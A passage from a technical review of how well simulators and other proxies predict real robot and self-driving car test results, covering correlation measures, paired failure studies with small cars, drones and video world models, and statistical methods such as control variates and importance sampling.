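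Even when the coverage difference is zero, the engineers may have forgotten a condition, such as black ice, or defined "wet" so broadly that it includes both drizzle and a flood. A combination of conditions also counts as covered after one test, even if the target will meet it every day. Above all, the measure describes only the scenarios, and the systems may respond to the same conditions in completely different ways.

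### Predictivity

A proxy can differ from its target in many details and still give the right answer to the question that engineers are asking. Predictivity means how well results on the proxy predict results on the target for a given task. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, measured it with what they called the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient. They scored several controllers both in simulation and in reality, then calculated the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores:

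r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(qᵢ − q̄) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(qᵢ − q̄)²).

Here sᵢ is controller i's score in simulation, qᵢ is its real score, and s̄ and q̄ are the averages. A value of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

Kadian and colleagues made a 3D scan of a laboratory, rebuilt it in a simulator called Habitat and tested nine navigation controllers in both places. The simulated room looked like the real one, but the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. The main cause was the way the simulator handled collisions, which more realistic images would not have fixed. Simulated robots slid along the walls they hit, and the controllers had learned to use this as a shortcut, but real robots get stuck. After they switched off the sliding and tuned the simulated noise, the correlation rose to 0.844.

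The improvement is convincing, but the figure of 0.844 is imprecise. With nine controllers, a 95% confidence interval for the true correlation runs from about 0.41 to 0.97. Kadian and colleagues also chose the settings that best fitted these nine controllers, so the correlation would probably be lower for new controllers.

Courchesne, Censi and Paull (2021), in *On Assessing the Usefulness of Proxy Domains for Developing and Evaluating Embodied Agents*, argue that a proxy has no value apart from a task. They define two measures of usefulness. Predictive usefulness is how well the proxy predicts the relative performance of different controllers on the target, and learning usefulness is how well a controller performs on the target after training on the proxy. A simulator with exaggerated sensor noise might train robust controllers but predict their real scores badly. Courchesne and colleagues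 also used their measures to set simulator parameters that engineers can't easily measure on the real machine.

### High correlation with a large error

Correlation does not change if every simulated score is 20 percentage points too high, or if every score is half what it should be. Engineers using a proxy with a correlation of 1 could therefore approve a system that fails far too often, unless they have tested the target enough to correct the error. When they have, correlation determines how much real testing the proxy can save.

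For example, *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) describes SIMPLER, a set of simulated environments for robot arms. The researchers placed photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects and tuned the simulated arm until it followed recorded movements of the real one. They then compared simulated and real results for several control policies. The table shows the results for six of these policies on the task of picking up a drinks can.

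| Policy | Real successes out of 75 | Real success rate | Simulated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1, fully trained | 64 | 85% | 86% |
| RT-1, 15% of the way through training | 69 | 92% | 71% |
| RT-2-X | 68 | 91% | 79% |
| RT-1-X | 57 | 76% | 57% |
| Octo-Base | 22 | 29% | 17% |
| RT-1, start of training | 10 | 13% | 3% |

The correlation is 0.98, but the average success rate is 64% in reality and 52% in simulation. The error is about 1 percentage point for the fully trained policy and 21 points for the one 15% of the way through training, so adding 12 points to every simulated result would not correct it.

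The correlation is so high largely because two of the policies are very bad. Among the best four, it is only about 0.62. Four policies are too few for a precise figure, but the problem is general, because it is easier to tell a good system from a terrible one than from another good one. Developers of a safety-critical system normally have to choose between good systems.

Li, Hsu and colleagues also measured whether the simulator put the policies in the right order. Their measure, mean maximum rank violation, takes each policy, finds the policy that the simulator most seriously misorders it with, and records the difference between their real success rates. It then averages these differences over all the policies. In the table, the simulator puts the fully trained RT-1 first, though in reality it was third. The largest violations are 6.7 points for each of the two RT-1 versions at the top of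 the table and 5.3 for RT-2-X. The other three policies have none, so the average is

(6.7 + 6.7 + 5.3 + 0 + 0 + 0)/6 ≈ 3.1 points.

This is low because the simulator misranked only policies that performed almost equally well. Five more successes in 75 attempts could easily be luck, so the real order of the top three is also uncertain. Some rank correlations count every swap equally, which would have made the simulator look worse than it was.

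In autonomous racing too, the ranking in simulation can differ from the real ranking. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) calls this a "performance flip". It recommends measuring stability and safety as well as lap times, and plotting how performance changes as delay and noise increase. These plots could explain a flip. For example, the fastest car in a simulator may brake at the last possible moment and crash when a real computer takes slightly longer to respond.

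Even a perfect ranking is little evidence that a system is safe, since the best of six policies may still fail too often. These studies also correlate results across controllers, while a safety engineer often has one controller and wants to know which scenarios it will fail. A simulator could rank controllers perfectly by their average scores and still predict the wrong failures for each of them. Researchers need to correlate results across scenarios for the same controller to answer the engineer's question.

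### Beyond the tested range

Measuring conformance or predictivity requires results from the target, but engineers need the proxy most in conditions where the target has not been tested. Suppose a simulator assumes that a car brakes at 7 m/s², while the real car brakes at only 6.3 m/s². From 10 m/s, the simulated car stops in 7.1 metres and the real one in 7.9. If engineers ran paired tests only up to this speed, they would measure an ε of 0.8 metres for the final stopping position and an almost perfect correlation between simulated and real stopping distances. From 30 m/s, the two cars stop in 64.3 and 71.4 metres, a difference of 7.1 metres, which is nine times the measured ε.

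Engineers who knew why the results differed could work this out, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. But they would then be relying on knowledge of the target's brakes as well as on the paired tests, so they would face the extrapolator's circle again. If the real brakes also overheated at high speed, even the corrected figure would be too low.

Coverage difference compares conditions instead of results, so engineers can calculate it between the paired tests they have run and the conditions the target will meet. If the target will meet "30 m/s on a wet road" but no paired test included it, neither the ε nor the correlation covers that condition.

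## Do failures found on a proxy appear on the real system?

A simulator can rank controllers correctly even when they fail in different scenarios there than on the real machine. To check whether failures match, researchers run each scenario on both and sort the results into four groups: pass on both, fail on both, pass only in the simulator (false confidence), and fail only in the simulator (false alarm). In an early experiment with a small car, 91% of the laps that failed in the simulator also failed on the car, but only 71% of those that passed in the simulator also passed on the car.

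### A small car and its simulator

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) ran that experiment with a 1:16 scale DonkeyCar and a simulated copy. Both drove single laps of an 11-metre track at up to 1.4 m/s, with no obstacles or traffic. A neural network trained on human driving used camera images to steer along the middle of the road. The researchers built the simulated track from a photograph of the real one and matched the simulated camera's lens, height and frame rate to the real camera's.

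With clean images, every network completed 50 laps without leaving the road. The researchers then provoked failures by corrupting the images as the car drove, using 19 effects such as blur, fog and noise, each at five strengths. With three network designs, this gave 285 pairs of laps. Their published totals imply roughly these outcomes:

| | Car fails | Car passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator fails | 181 | 18 | 199 |
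| Simulator passes | 25 | 61 | 86 |
| Total | 206 | 79 | 285 |

(Two of the published tables differ by two on how many simulated laps passed, so some of these counts may be slightly off.)

The simulator caught 88% of the car's failures. In 21 of the 25 it missed, the car left the track and could not return to it. Failures were very common in this experiment, which makes the simulator look more useful than it would be for a mature system. If the car failed 1% of scenarios and the simulator's error rates stayed the same, only about 1 in 27 failures found in the simulator would also occur on the car.

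The simulator overestimated the real car's performance under some image changes and underestimated it under others. When the researchers changed the brightness, contrast or saturation, the simulated car passed 18 of 45 laps and the real car only 7. When they lowered the image resolution, the simulated car passed 30 laps and the real car 35.

The researchers also tried adversarial attacks, adding to every image a fixed pattern calculated to make the network steer the wrong way. The simulated car failed 32 of 36 such laps, including all 22 that the real car failed. The other 10 were false alarms. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noise in real images weakens the attack, and conclude that developers can reliably test such attacks in simulation alone. That seems too confident, since a simulator that missed one failure in eight could still have caught all 22 by luck.

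The researchers trained each network design twice, once on simulated laps and once on real ones, so the simulated and real cars ran differently trained networks. Some disagreements may have come from the training rather than the simulator. A developer would normally run the same trained network on both cars, and might see better or worse agreement.

The team also looked for a way to identify unreliable simulated passes. They ran the network several times on each image, switching off random parts of the network each time, and measured how much its steering varied. Retesting only the less certain half of the 86 passes would have taken 42 laps on the real car and exposed 21 of the 25 hidden failures. Stocco and colleagues report a loss of 5% because they divide the four remaining failures by all 86 passes, but those four are 16% of the hidden failures. In all four, the car left the track for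 good.

### Recorded images and actual driving

A set of recorded images is a simpler proxy for driving. Engineers show the images to the network one at a time and compare its steering with the correct steering. The test takes few resources, but the network's steering doesn't affect the next image.

Haq and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, compared testing steering networks on images with testing them as they drove in a simulator, using two networks and 50 random scenarios. A network failed the image test if its steering differed from the simulator autopilot's by more than 2.5° on average. It failed the driving test if it strayed more than about 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane. In many of the scenarios where a network failed the driving test, it had passed the image test. They concluded that image tests are too optimistic, because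 small steering errors build up only when the network is driving.

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, repeated the comparison on their own simulated track and got a similar result. They then calculated the steering error from only the three seconds before the car left the road, instead of averaging it over a whole lap. They also took the correct steering angle from the most similar image in the training data, because an autopilot that stays in its lane soon sees different images than a network drifting out of it does. The table combines the results for the two networks.

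| Test | Failures missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, whole lap | 20 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Simulator, last three seconds | 2 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Small physical car, last three seconds | 4 of 36 | 9 of 36 |

(In the text of their paper they count two fewer missed failures on the physical car than in their table.)

Averaging the error over a whole lap hides short lapses. A network that is wrong by 5° for three seconds of a ten-second lap and by 0.5° for the rest has an average error of 1.85°, which passes. The nine false alarms on the physical car had a different cause, at least for the network the researchers examined closely. That network steered safely but differently from the human driver, for example by starting a left turn a few frames earlier.

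These results explain why the original image test missed so many failures, but they don't provide a better test to use in advance. The researchers could pick out the right three seconds only because they knew when the car had left the road, and the images came from the failed drive. An engineer with ordinary recordings would have to check every three-second stretch and would probably get more false alarms. The recordings might also lack images of the road from the odd angles a car reaches only after its own mistakes.

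### Real cameras and virtual obstacles

These early experiments showed that some failures do not carry over, but did not isolate which part of the simulator was responsible. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, investigated this by replacing the simulator with reality one part at a time. They ran hundreds of tests with a DonkeyCar that had to keep its lane and avoid obstacles in two indoor rooms, and compared four set-ups:

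| Set-up | Motion | Camera and depth sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | Simulated | Simulated |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Real | Simulated |
| Mixed reality | Real | Real, with virtual obstacles added |
| Real test | Real | Real |

In mixed reality, a motion-capture system tracks the real car 100 times a second so the computer can draw each virtual obstacle into the camera image at the right place and size. For the depth sensor, the computer compares the real and virtual distances at every pixel and keeps the shorter one, because the nearer object would hide the other.

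Using a real car made the motion more realistic, but the simulated sensors still made the car behave differently from the fully real one. Mixed reality came closest to the real tests on every measure and was the only method that reproduced the real car's failures. Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that differences in sensing affected the car's behaviour more than differences in motion did.

This may not hold at higher speeds. A small car in a six-metre room is unlikely to skid or overheat its brakes. The researchers also ran the driving software on the same workstation in all four set-ups. This made the comparison fairer, but it meant the tests could not show any difference in delay between that workstation and an onboard computer. Mixed reality still needs the real vehicle, so it is most useful when the danger comes from what the vehicle might hit.

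### Agreement between simulators

Borg and colleagues tested a driver-assistance system in two industrial simulators, and the results agreed poorly, according to a 2021 paper by Stocco and colleagues. The comparison didn't include a physical car, so nobody could tell which simulator was closer to a real car's behavior, or whether either was close. The poor agreement does show that a failure in one simulator may come from the simulator itself.

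Later researchers tried to use such differences by running the same tests in two simulators and combining the predictions, an approach called "digital siblings." This can reduce either missed failures or false alarms, depending on how engineers combine the predictions. Suppose that each simulator misses 30% of real failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of the scenarios that the real car would pass, and that the simulators' mistakes are independent. If engineers count a scenario as failed when either simulator fails it, they miss only 9% of failures but raise false alarms in almost 10% of safe scenarios. If they require both simulators to fail, they miss 51% of failures but raise hardly any false alarms. If the two simulators always make the same mistakes, combining their predictions doesn't change either error rate.

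In their survey of 235 studies, Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that the digital siblings' combined predictions were evaluated against a digital twin of a small car, which is a third simulator. The result supports using several simulators to predict another one, but agreement among simulators is not evidence of agreement with a real car. Lambertenghi and colleagues make the same point about MultiSim, a more recent tool that searches for failures across several simulators.

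### Drones

In *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems*, MazraehKhatiri (2026) tried to reproduce a real drone flight in simulation. The drone had flown past a 12-metre cargo container in an empty car park. A search program moved, resized and rotated a simulated obstacle until a simulated drone flew nearly the same path.

The program ran ten searches from each of two starting positions. From the worse one, it reduced the Fréchet distance, the largest gap between the simulated and real flight paths, from 6.9 metres to 1.1. The sum of the distances along the whole path fell from 384 to 63. Repeated runs of an identical simulation differed by about 58 on this second measure, so the program could hardly have matched the real flight more closely.

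But the simulator could closely match one flight and still represent the drone incorrectly. The searches ended with different obstacles that all produced nearly the same path, so an obstacle of the wrong size could be compensating for an error in the simulated drone. A harder test would be to fit the simulator to one flight, move the container, and then check whether the simulator predicts a second flight.

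MazraehKhatiri also used the program to look for crashes, starting from a new simulated scenario in which the drone flew safely round a large building. The program added a second obstacle and searched for positions that would bring the drone dangerously close. In the resulting scenarios, the drone crashed in 25% of runs and came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle in 84%. These scenarios are useful leads for engineers, but the experiment did not test them in real flights, so nobody knows how many of the crashes would also happen there.

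The robot manufacturer ANYbotics has since adopted the method to check new navigation software for its four-legged robot, ANYmal, before release. In a pilot study, one algorithm completed 40% of the simulated missions and an improved one completed 71%. This suggests that the tests can distinguish good software from bad, but the figures don't show how many of the simulated failures also occurred on the real robot.

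### Robot arms in generated video

Researchers have recently begun to use world models as test proxies. A world model is a neural network trained on recordings to predict what happens next, so engineers do not have to program the physics or build every object by hand. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) tested Google DeepMind's robot-control networks inside a version of the company's video generator, Veo, further trained on robot data.

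The test begins with images from four cameras around a two-armed robot. The control network computes the next movements from these images, and the video model generates what the cameras would then see. The generated images are fed back to the network, and the cycle continues for eight seconds. People then watch the video and judge whether the robot completed its task.

The team compared these predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. For familiar tasks, they tested eight versions of the control network on 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The video model ranked the versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real robot achieved.

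They also edited the starting images to change the background, add large or small soft toys as distractions, or add an unfamiliar object, which they told the robot to move instead of the original one. They then built matching scenes in the laboratory. The video model correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would cause the most trouble and the toys the least. For the best version of the network, the correlation between predicted and real success rates across these changes was 0.86. That figure is very imprecise because there were so few kinds of change, but the team also found strong correlations when they compared different versions of the network under the same change.

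These comparisons use average success rates, so they don't show whether the video model predicted failure in the same trials that failed on the real system. Because the team ran matching trials, they could settle this by publishing the verdicts for each pair.

The safety tests came closer to showing whether failures found on a proxy appear on the real system. The researchers used a video model to generate scenes containing a hazard and looked for dangerous behaviour. In one scene, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The researchers recreated these scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour. This shows that a video model can find real hazards without endangering anyone, but the paper doesn't report how many predicted hazards failed to appear or how many real ones the model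 missed.

The video model also makes mistakes that a conventional simulator would not. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. Choromanski and colleagues say that contact with small objects is still hard to generate, and that they have not yet generated consistent videos of a minute or more. Tests on short videos could therefore miss later failures, such as a robot knocking over a glass after eight seconds of safe behavior.

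Developers of self-driving cars are building world models, which are learned simulators. In 2025, Wayve described one for testing safety by editing recorded scenes, and Waymo has announced one that generates data for several sensors at once. Failures often happen when the car leaves the recorded path, and Lambertenghi and colleagues warn in their survey that a learned simulator may be wrong in that situation even if it matches recorded drives.

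### Chance can look like a gap

The same machine can pass a scenario once and fail it the next time. Suppose a real drone had the same 25% chance of crashing as the simulated drone in MazraehKhatiri's scenarios. If testers flew such a scenario once in simulation and once in reality, the two verdicts would differ with probability 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5%. The testers might wrongly blame the difference on the reality gap.

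In general, if the proxy fails a scenario with probability p and the target with probability q, single runs of each disagree with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

Two runs of the proxy disagree with each other with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the target with probability 2q(1 − q). If testers subtract the average of these two figures from the first one, they are left with

(p − q)².

The gap between proxy and target is zero when the two systems are equally likely to fail. To distinguish a gap from chance, a study should repeat each scenario on both systems and check whether proxy and target disagree more often than repeated runs of the same system do.

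If the simulated drone crashed in 25% of runs and the real one in 55%, for example, a simulated run and a real run would disagree 52.5% of the time. Chance would account for 43.5 percentage points of this and the difference in crash rates for only 9, even though the real drone would crash more than twice as often. Testers should therefore report both failure rates as well as the disagreement. They would need about 40 runs on each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

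Testers can make a simulator's runs identical by fixing its random numbers, but the single verdict they get may be unusual for that scenario. Repeating only the simulated runs does not help either, because the real machine's behaviour also varies between runs. MazraehKhatiri measured the variation between simulated runs, but had only one real flight to compare them with.

In the 2021 experiment, Stocco and colleagues drove each corrupted lap only once on the proxy and once on the real system. They had checked that the first 25 clean laps resembled the next 25, but a car close to failing may vary much more. The direction of the disagreements still gives some information, because without a gap between the two systems, chance should produce about as many false alarms as missed failures. The experiment had 25 missed failures and 18 false alarms, and chance would produce a split at least that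 uneven about a third of the time.

The evidence for a gap between the simulator and the real car is stronger when the severity of the failures is included. Stocco and colleagues scored each lap by whether the car recovered and how early it left the road. The result was worse on the real car in 76 pairs and worse in the simulator in 44. If the pairs were independent, chance would produce such an uneven split only about once in 200 experiments, so the gap was probably real. An even split would not have ruled out a gap, because a simulator can make the lighting too easy to handle and the resolution too hard, and the two errors can cancel in the totals.

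### Why more realistic images may not change the verdict

Of the 235 studies in the 2026 survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 179 (76%) try to reduce the reality gap, often by making the simulated camera images or laser scans more realistic. A difference in images matters to a test only if it changes the car's behaviour enough to turn a pass into a failure or the reverse, and more realistic clouds might not change the behaviour at all. Comparing images would not reveal a delay of a tenth of a second in the real car's braking. At 30 m/s, that delay adds three metres to the stopping distance, so the real car would hit a pedestrian if the simulated car had stopped only two metres short.

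Other measurements that don't show whether a test passed or failed can mislead in the same way. In the 2021 experiment, the steering angles of the simulated and real cars did not differ significantly, but their paths did, with the real car following a more jagged line. A researcher who had compared only the steering angles would have concluded that the simulator was an excellent proxy.

Making real and simulated images look more alike does not always make a network respond to them more similarly. In the 2023 replication, Stocco and colleagues used a neural network to translate real images into the style of the simulator. For one steering network trained on real images, this reduced the average difference between its errors on real and simulated images from 0.08 to 0.06, on a scale where 0.1 is 2.5°. But the share of image sequences with a difference below 0.1 fell from 74% to 39%. Positive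 and negative differences probably cancelled out in the average.

Researchers could learn more by measuring every step from the sensor to the test verdict in the same experiment. The survey groups measurements into four families: sensor data and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle motion, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 of the 235 studies include measurements from more than one family, nine from at least three, and three from all four. Even these studies do not necessarily show that a difference in one family caused a difference in another. To show that, researchers could add a known amount of blur or delay to a simulator, increase it gradually, and record when the car's behaviour changes and when the verdict does.

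The mixed-reality experiment shows that better sensing can improve the agreement between failures on the proxy and failures on the real system. It could show this because it also included real tests. Without them, it would have shown only that the images looked better.

### Full-size vehicles and severe failures

The experiments show that proxies can find real failures, and that engineers should not treat a pass on a proxy as a pass on the target. Error rates differed between experiments, and there is little reason to expect a typical one. With the same small car on the same track, the simulator missed 25 failures caused by corrupted images and none caused by adversarial attacks, so a single accuracy figure for that simulator would be wrong for both.

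Most of these counts come from a light car that drives at walking pace. That car is itself a proxy, so even perfect agreement with its simulator would not show that the results apply to a full-size car. Only one study in the survey focuses on whether a small vehicle is a valid substitute for a full-size one.

In the survey, 76 studies used full-size vehicles and nine used small vehicles or robots. Fremont and colleagues, for example, specified scenarios in simulation and then ran matching ones with a real car. But full-size cars appear most often in studies of vehicle motion, where researchers may compare speeds or paths without comparing verdicts. Of all 235 studies, 26 report collision rates and only eight report how often the system passed, failed or needed a human to take over. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for shared sets of paired tests that give all four outcomes. Other researchers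 could rarely build such sets from existing work, because 188 of the studies released no code, data or other materials.

Severe failures are harder to study because researchers can let a small car leave the track 200 times, but can't let a full-size car hit pedestrians. They can use foam dummies and low speeds, or stop the test just before a collision. Paired tests on full-size vehicles therefore tend to cover milder failures, which may have different causes from severe ones. For example, a simulator might reproduce how a car misjudges a stationary dummy on a test track, but not how it skids on a wet motorway.

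## How much real testing can a proxy save?

Engineers can use paired tests to find a proxy's errors and correct them. A team that can run only a hundred tests on the target might run thousands on the proxy, then combine the results to estimate the target's average performance more precisely than it could from the hundred tests alone. The proxy can also help the team choose which scenarios to run on the target. How much real testing the proxy saves depends mainly on how strongly the two systems' results correlate across scenarios.

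### Correcting for an unlucky sample

Suppose engineers want to know a car's average stopping distance in the conditions it will meet in service. They run 100 paired tests, in which the real car averages 45 metres and the simulated car 42. They then simulate another 900 scenarios, chosen at random from the same conditions, and the simulated car averages only 40 metres. The 100 paired scenarios were therefore probably harder than usual, perhaps because more of the roads happened to be wet, and the real average of 45 metres is probably too high. The engineers can correct it:

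45 − 0.9 × (42 − 40) = 43.2 m.

Statisticians call the simulated result a control variate, meaning a cheap measurement, correlated with an expensive one, that sharpens the estimate of the expensive one's average. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, applied the method to self-driving cars and a walking robot. With n paired tests and k tests on the proxy alone, their estimate is

average of F − β · (average of G in the pairs − average of G in the proxy-only tests),

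where F is a result on the target and G a result on the proxy. The best multiplier is

β = k/(n + k) · Cov(F, G)/Var(G).

The fraction Cov(F, G)/Var(G), which is 1 in this example, is the slope of the line that best predicts real results from simulated ones. The factor k/(n + k), here 900/1,000, makes the correction slightly smaller because an average of 900 simulated tests is a little imprecise.

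With this β, the variance of the estimate is

Var(F)/n · (1 − ρ²k/(n + k)),

where ρ is the correlation between F and G. Without the proxy, the variance would be Var(F)/n. Dividing n by the expression in brackets therefore gives the number of real tests that would be equally precise. The table shows what 100 paired tests are worth.

| Correlation ρ | With 900 extra proxy tests | With unlimited proxy tests |
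|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 100 real tests | 100 real tests |
| 0.5 | 129 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 179 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 369 | 526 |
| 0.99 | 848 | 5,025 |

The saving depends on the square of the correlation between proxy and real results, so the correlation must be very high before a proxy saves much real testing. At a correlation of 0.5, even unlimited simulated tests improve the estimate only as much as adding 33 real tests to every 100 already run.

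Luo and colleagues also derive the best way to divide a budget between real and simulated tests. If a real test costs 100 times as much as a simulated one and the correlation is 0.9, the best ratio is about 20 simulations per real test. A budget for 100 real tests then gives the precision of about 360. At a correlation of 0.5, the best ratio is about six to one, and the same budget gives the precision of 119 real tests. At 0.07, the simulations aren't worth their cost.

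### Why a bad proxy does not bias the estimate

A constant error in the simulator cancels out because it shifts both simulated averages equally. If the simulated distances have no relation to the real ones, β is close to zero and the estimate is roughly the average of the real tests.

This works because the paired scenarios and the proxy-only scenarios both come from the conditions the car will meet in service. The two simulated averages differ only by chance, so the correction averages zero over many repetitions.

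If the paired and proxy-only scenarios come from different conditions, the proxy's errors enter the estimate. Suppose the engineers ran their pairs only on dry roads, for safety, but simulated all kinds of weather, and the proxy-only tests averaged 46 metres. The formula would give 45 − 0.9 × (42 − 46) = 48.6 metres. The extra 3.6 metres come entirely from how the simulator models rain, which no real test has checked. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that developers often collect data from unusually interesting or dangerous scenarios, which breaks the assumption that both sets come from the same conditions.

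Calculating β from the same pairs used in the estimate also introduces a slight bias. The bias shrinks quickly as the number of pairs grows, and engineers can avoid it by calculating β from separate data.

### Intersections and a walking robot

The most impressive result in *Sim2Val* comes from road tests at intersections. The researchers had 138 real drives, each with a simulated counterpart, and 781 more simulated drives. They estimated the average distance between the car and the nearest other vehicle. The control variate cut the variance of this estimate by 83%, which by calculation made it as precise as an estimate from 807 real drives alone. Even a perfect simulator could have raised that equivalent only to 919, the total number of simulated drives.

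The set-up made a high correlation easier to achieve. The simulator rebuilt each recorded scene, replayed two seconds of it and then let the same driving software take over for the next eight. The distance to the nearest vehicle had a standard deviation of about 12 metres around an average of less than 11. Differences in traffic density presumably caused much of that variation, and the simulator copied the traffic from the recording. But the variance fell by almost as much, 82%, for the car's distance from the centre of its lane, which depends more on how the car drives.

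The method saved almost no real testing on a four-legged robot. Luo and colleagues measured how closely the robot followed commands to move at a given speed and direction, using 200 paired real and simulated tests and 400 more simulated ones. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.07, and the variance of the estimate fell by only 0.3%.

They then used 50 of the pairs to train a small neural network to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command. Replacing the raw simulated result with the network's prediction raised the correlation to 0.62. They calculate that 145 pairs would then match 200 real tests, but this leaves out the 50 pairs used to train the network, so the total is 195. The measured variance fell by only about 6%, which makes the 200 pairs worth about 213 real tests.

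The simulator may also have contributed little to the improvement. The simulated error alone predicted almost nothing, so the network probably learned mainly which commands the real robot has difficulty executing. Training another network on the commands alone would have shown whether this was the case.

A learned correction requires less new testing if engineers can train it on data they already have. Luo and colleagues compared two kinds of driving simulation and found that a network trained only on other types of traffic scene still improved the correlation between their results, without using up any of the paired tests.

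In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) extended this idea to cases where engineers can't match each real test with a proxy test. For example, they couldn't copy real trials of a block-stacking robot into a simulator because they hadn't measured exactly where the blocks lay. Their method trains a predictor on any related results, such as those from a simulator, another country or an earlier version of the system. It then corrects the predictor's average using tests of the target in the conditions of interest. Results from American roads cut the variance of an estimate for German roads by 15–20%, which is equivalent to having 18–25% more German tests. The researchers still needed some tests on German scenes, plus about 87,000 other German recordings to run the predictor on. Results from five earlier versions of driving software cut the variance for the newest version by 38%. The software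 did not control a real car in either driving experiment.

### Intervals for small samples

A formula for an estimate's margin of error that works for thousands of tests may give too small a margin for sixty. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) gives confidence intervals that are valid for any number of tests, provided that every score lies between 0 and 1. The method averages the difference between the real and simulated scores in the pairs, then adds this to the average of all the simulated scores, which amounts to always setting β to 1.

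The experiments tested a robot arm that had to pick up toy kitchen objects and put them on a plate or in a box. About 120 objects were each modelled in 3D from a single photograph, so that the real trials could be repeated in a simulator. The extra simulated trials used hundreds or thousands of other object models. The table shows how many real trials the simulator saved with 60 pairs of real and simulated trials.

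| Control software and task | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to pick up a tomato, tested on other objects | 0.70 | Over 25% |
| General-purpose network, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General-purpose network, without the hardest position | −0.05 | None |

In the last test, the real robot's average score was 0.98, so there was hardly any variation for the simulator to predict. Subtracting an unrelated simulated score from each real one doubled the variance, from 0.014 to 0.029. This made the estimate less precise but did not bias it. The multiplier in *Sim2Val* would have shrunk towards zero and avoided most of the increase. The same difficulty is likely with safety-critical systems, because they ought to succeed nearly every time.

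The method's estimate also depends on how the extra simulated objects are sampled. The general-purpose network, tested from all four positions, had an average simulated score of 0.82 on the paired objects and 0.77 on the extra ones, so the method would lower the network's real average of 0.825 to about 0.78. This correction is right if the extra objects are a fair sample of what the robot will handle, but not if the library that supplied them just contained more awkward shapes. A collection of thousands of real objects with matching 3D models would solve the problem, but Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has one yet.

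They also checked the intervals from *Sim2Val* on artificial data with a known average. With 100 pairs, the intervals sometimes became too narrow as the number of simulated tests grew, and missed the true average more often than they should. At very high confidence levels, the intervals were too wide. Luo and colleagues offer several ways to calculate an interval. The most cautious, Chebyshev's inequality, requires 100 standard errors on either side of the estimate for 99.99% confidence. The usual bell-curve formula requires fewer than four, but it needs enough tests for the bell curve to apply.

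### Good averages and rare failures

Measuring a car's average clearance from pedestrians, however precisely, doesn't show whether the car sometimes hits them. The average is 2 metres both for a car that always passes at that distance and for one that leaves 2.02 metres in 99 encounters out of 100 and hits the hundredth pedestrian. Luo and colleagues say their method covers only average performance, and they leave measures of the worst outcomes to future work.

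Engineers could instead estimate the failure rate, which is also an average, with each failure counted as 1 and each pass as 0. But a proxy saves little real testing here when failures are rare. The fairly good proxy described earlier caught 7 of the target's 10 failures in 1,000 scenarios and raised 50 false alarms. Its results have a correlation of only 0.28 with the target's, because the false alarms far outnumber the real failures. With unlimited tests on this proxy, 100 real tests would give an estimate as precise as 108 real tests would without it.

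If the target passes all 100 real tests, the method fails. The real results don't vary, so β is zero, and the formula gives a failure rate of zero with zero variance. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be about 3%.

### Testing hard scenarios more often

To estimate a collision probability of one in a million to within about 10%, engineers would need roughly 100 million randomly chosen scenarios. They can use far fewer if they choose hard scenarios more often and then give each failure less weight to compensate, a technique called importance sampling.

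Suppose rainy nights make up 1% of a car's driving, and engineers devote half of their 1,000 tests to them. The car fails 100 of the 500 tests on rainy nights and none of the others. Rainy nights are 50 times as common in the tests as on the road, so each failure counts as 1/50. The estimated failure rate is therefore

100 × (1/50)/1,000 = 0.2%.

Even if the engineers choose hard scenarios badly, this estimate stays unbiased as long as every scenario in which the car could fail has some chance of being selected. But a bad choice makes the estimate unstable. Ordinary conditions are about half as common in these tests as on the road, so each failure in them counts almost double. A single failure in ordinary conditions, such as on a sunny afternoon, would raise the estimate from 0.2% to 0.4%.

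A proxy can help engineers choose which scenarios to test in more detail. In *Transfer Importance Sampling*, Winkelmann, Vasconi and Müller (2022) studied pedestrians who step into the road in front of a self-driving car. They ran scenarios in a simple two-dimensional simulator and fitted a surrogate model to the results, a statistical model that predicts the outcomes of tests not yet run. They then drew scenarios at random from realistic conditions and kept each one with a probability equal to its predicted chance of a collision. They ran only these in a detailed three-dimensional simulator, which took about 90 seconds per run. They weighted each collision in inverse proportion to the scenario's predicted chance of a collision, which gave an unbiased estimate of the collision rate in the detailed simulator.

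Winkelmann and colleagues warn about collisions that the simple simulator never produces. If the predicted chance of a collision is close to zero in scenarios where the detailed simulator produces many, an estimate can settle on one value and then jump much later, when a test samples one of those scenarios. Raising the smallest predicted chances reduces this risk but sends more harmless scenarios to the detailed simulator. Winkelmann and colleagues suggest using the same method to choose tests for a closed course, though both of their test set-ups were simulators.

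### Surrogate models of the vehicle

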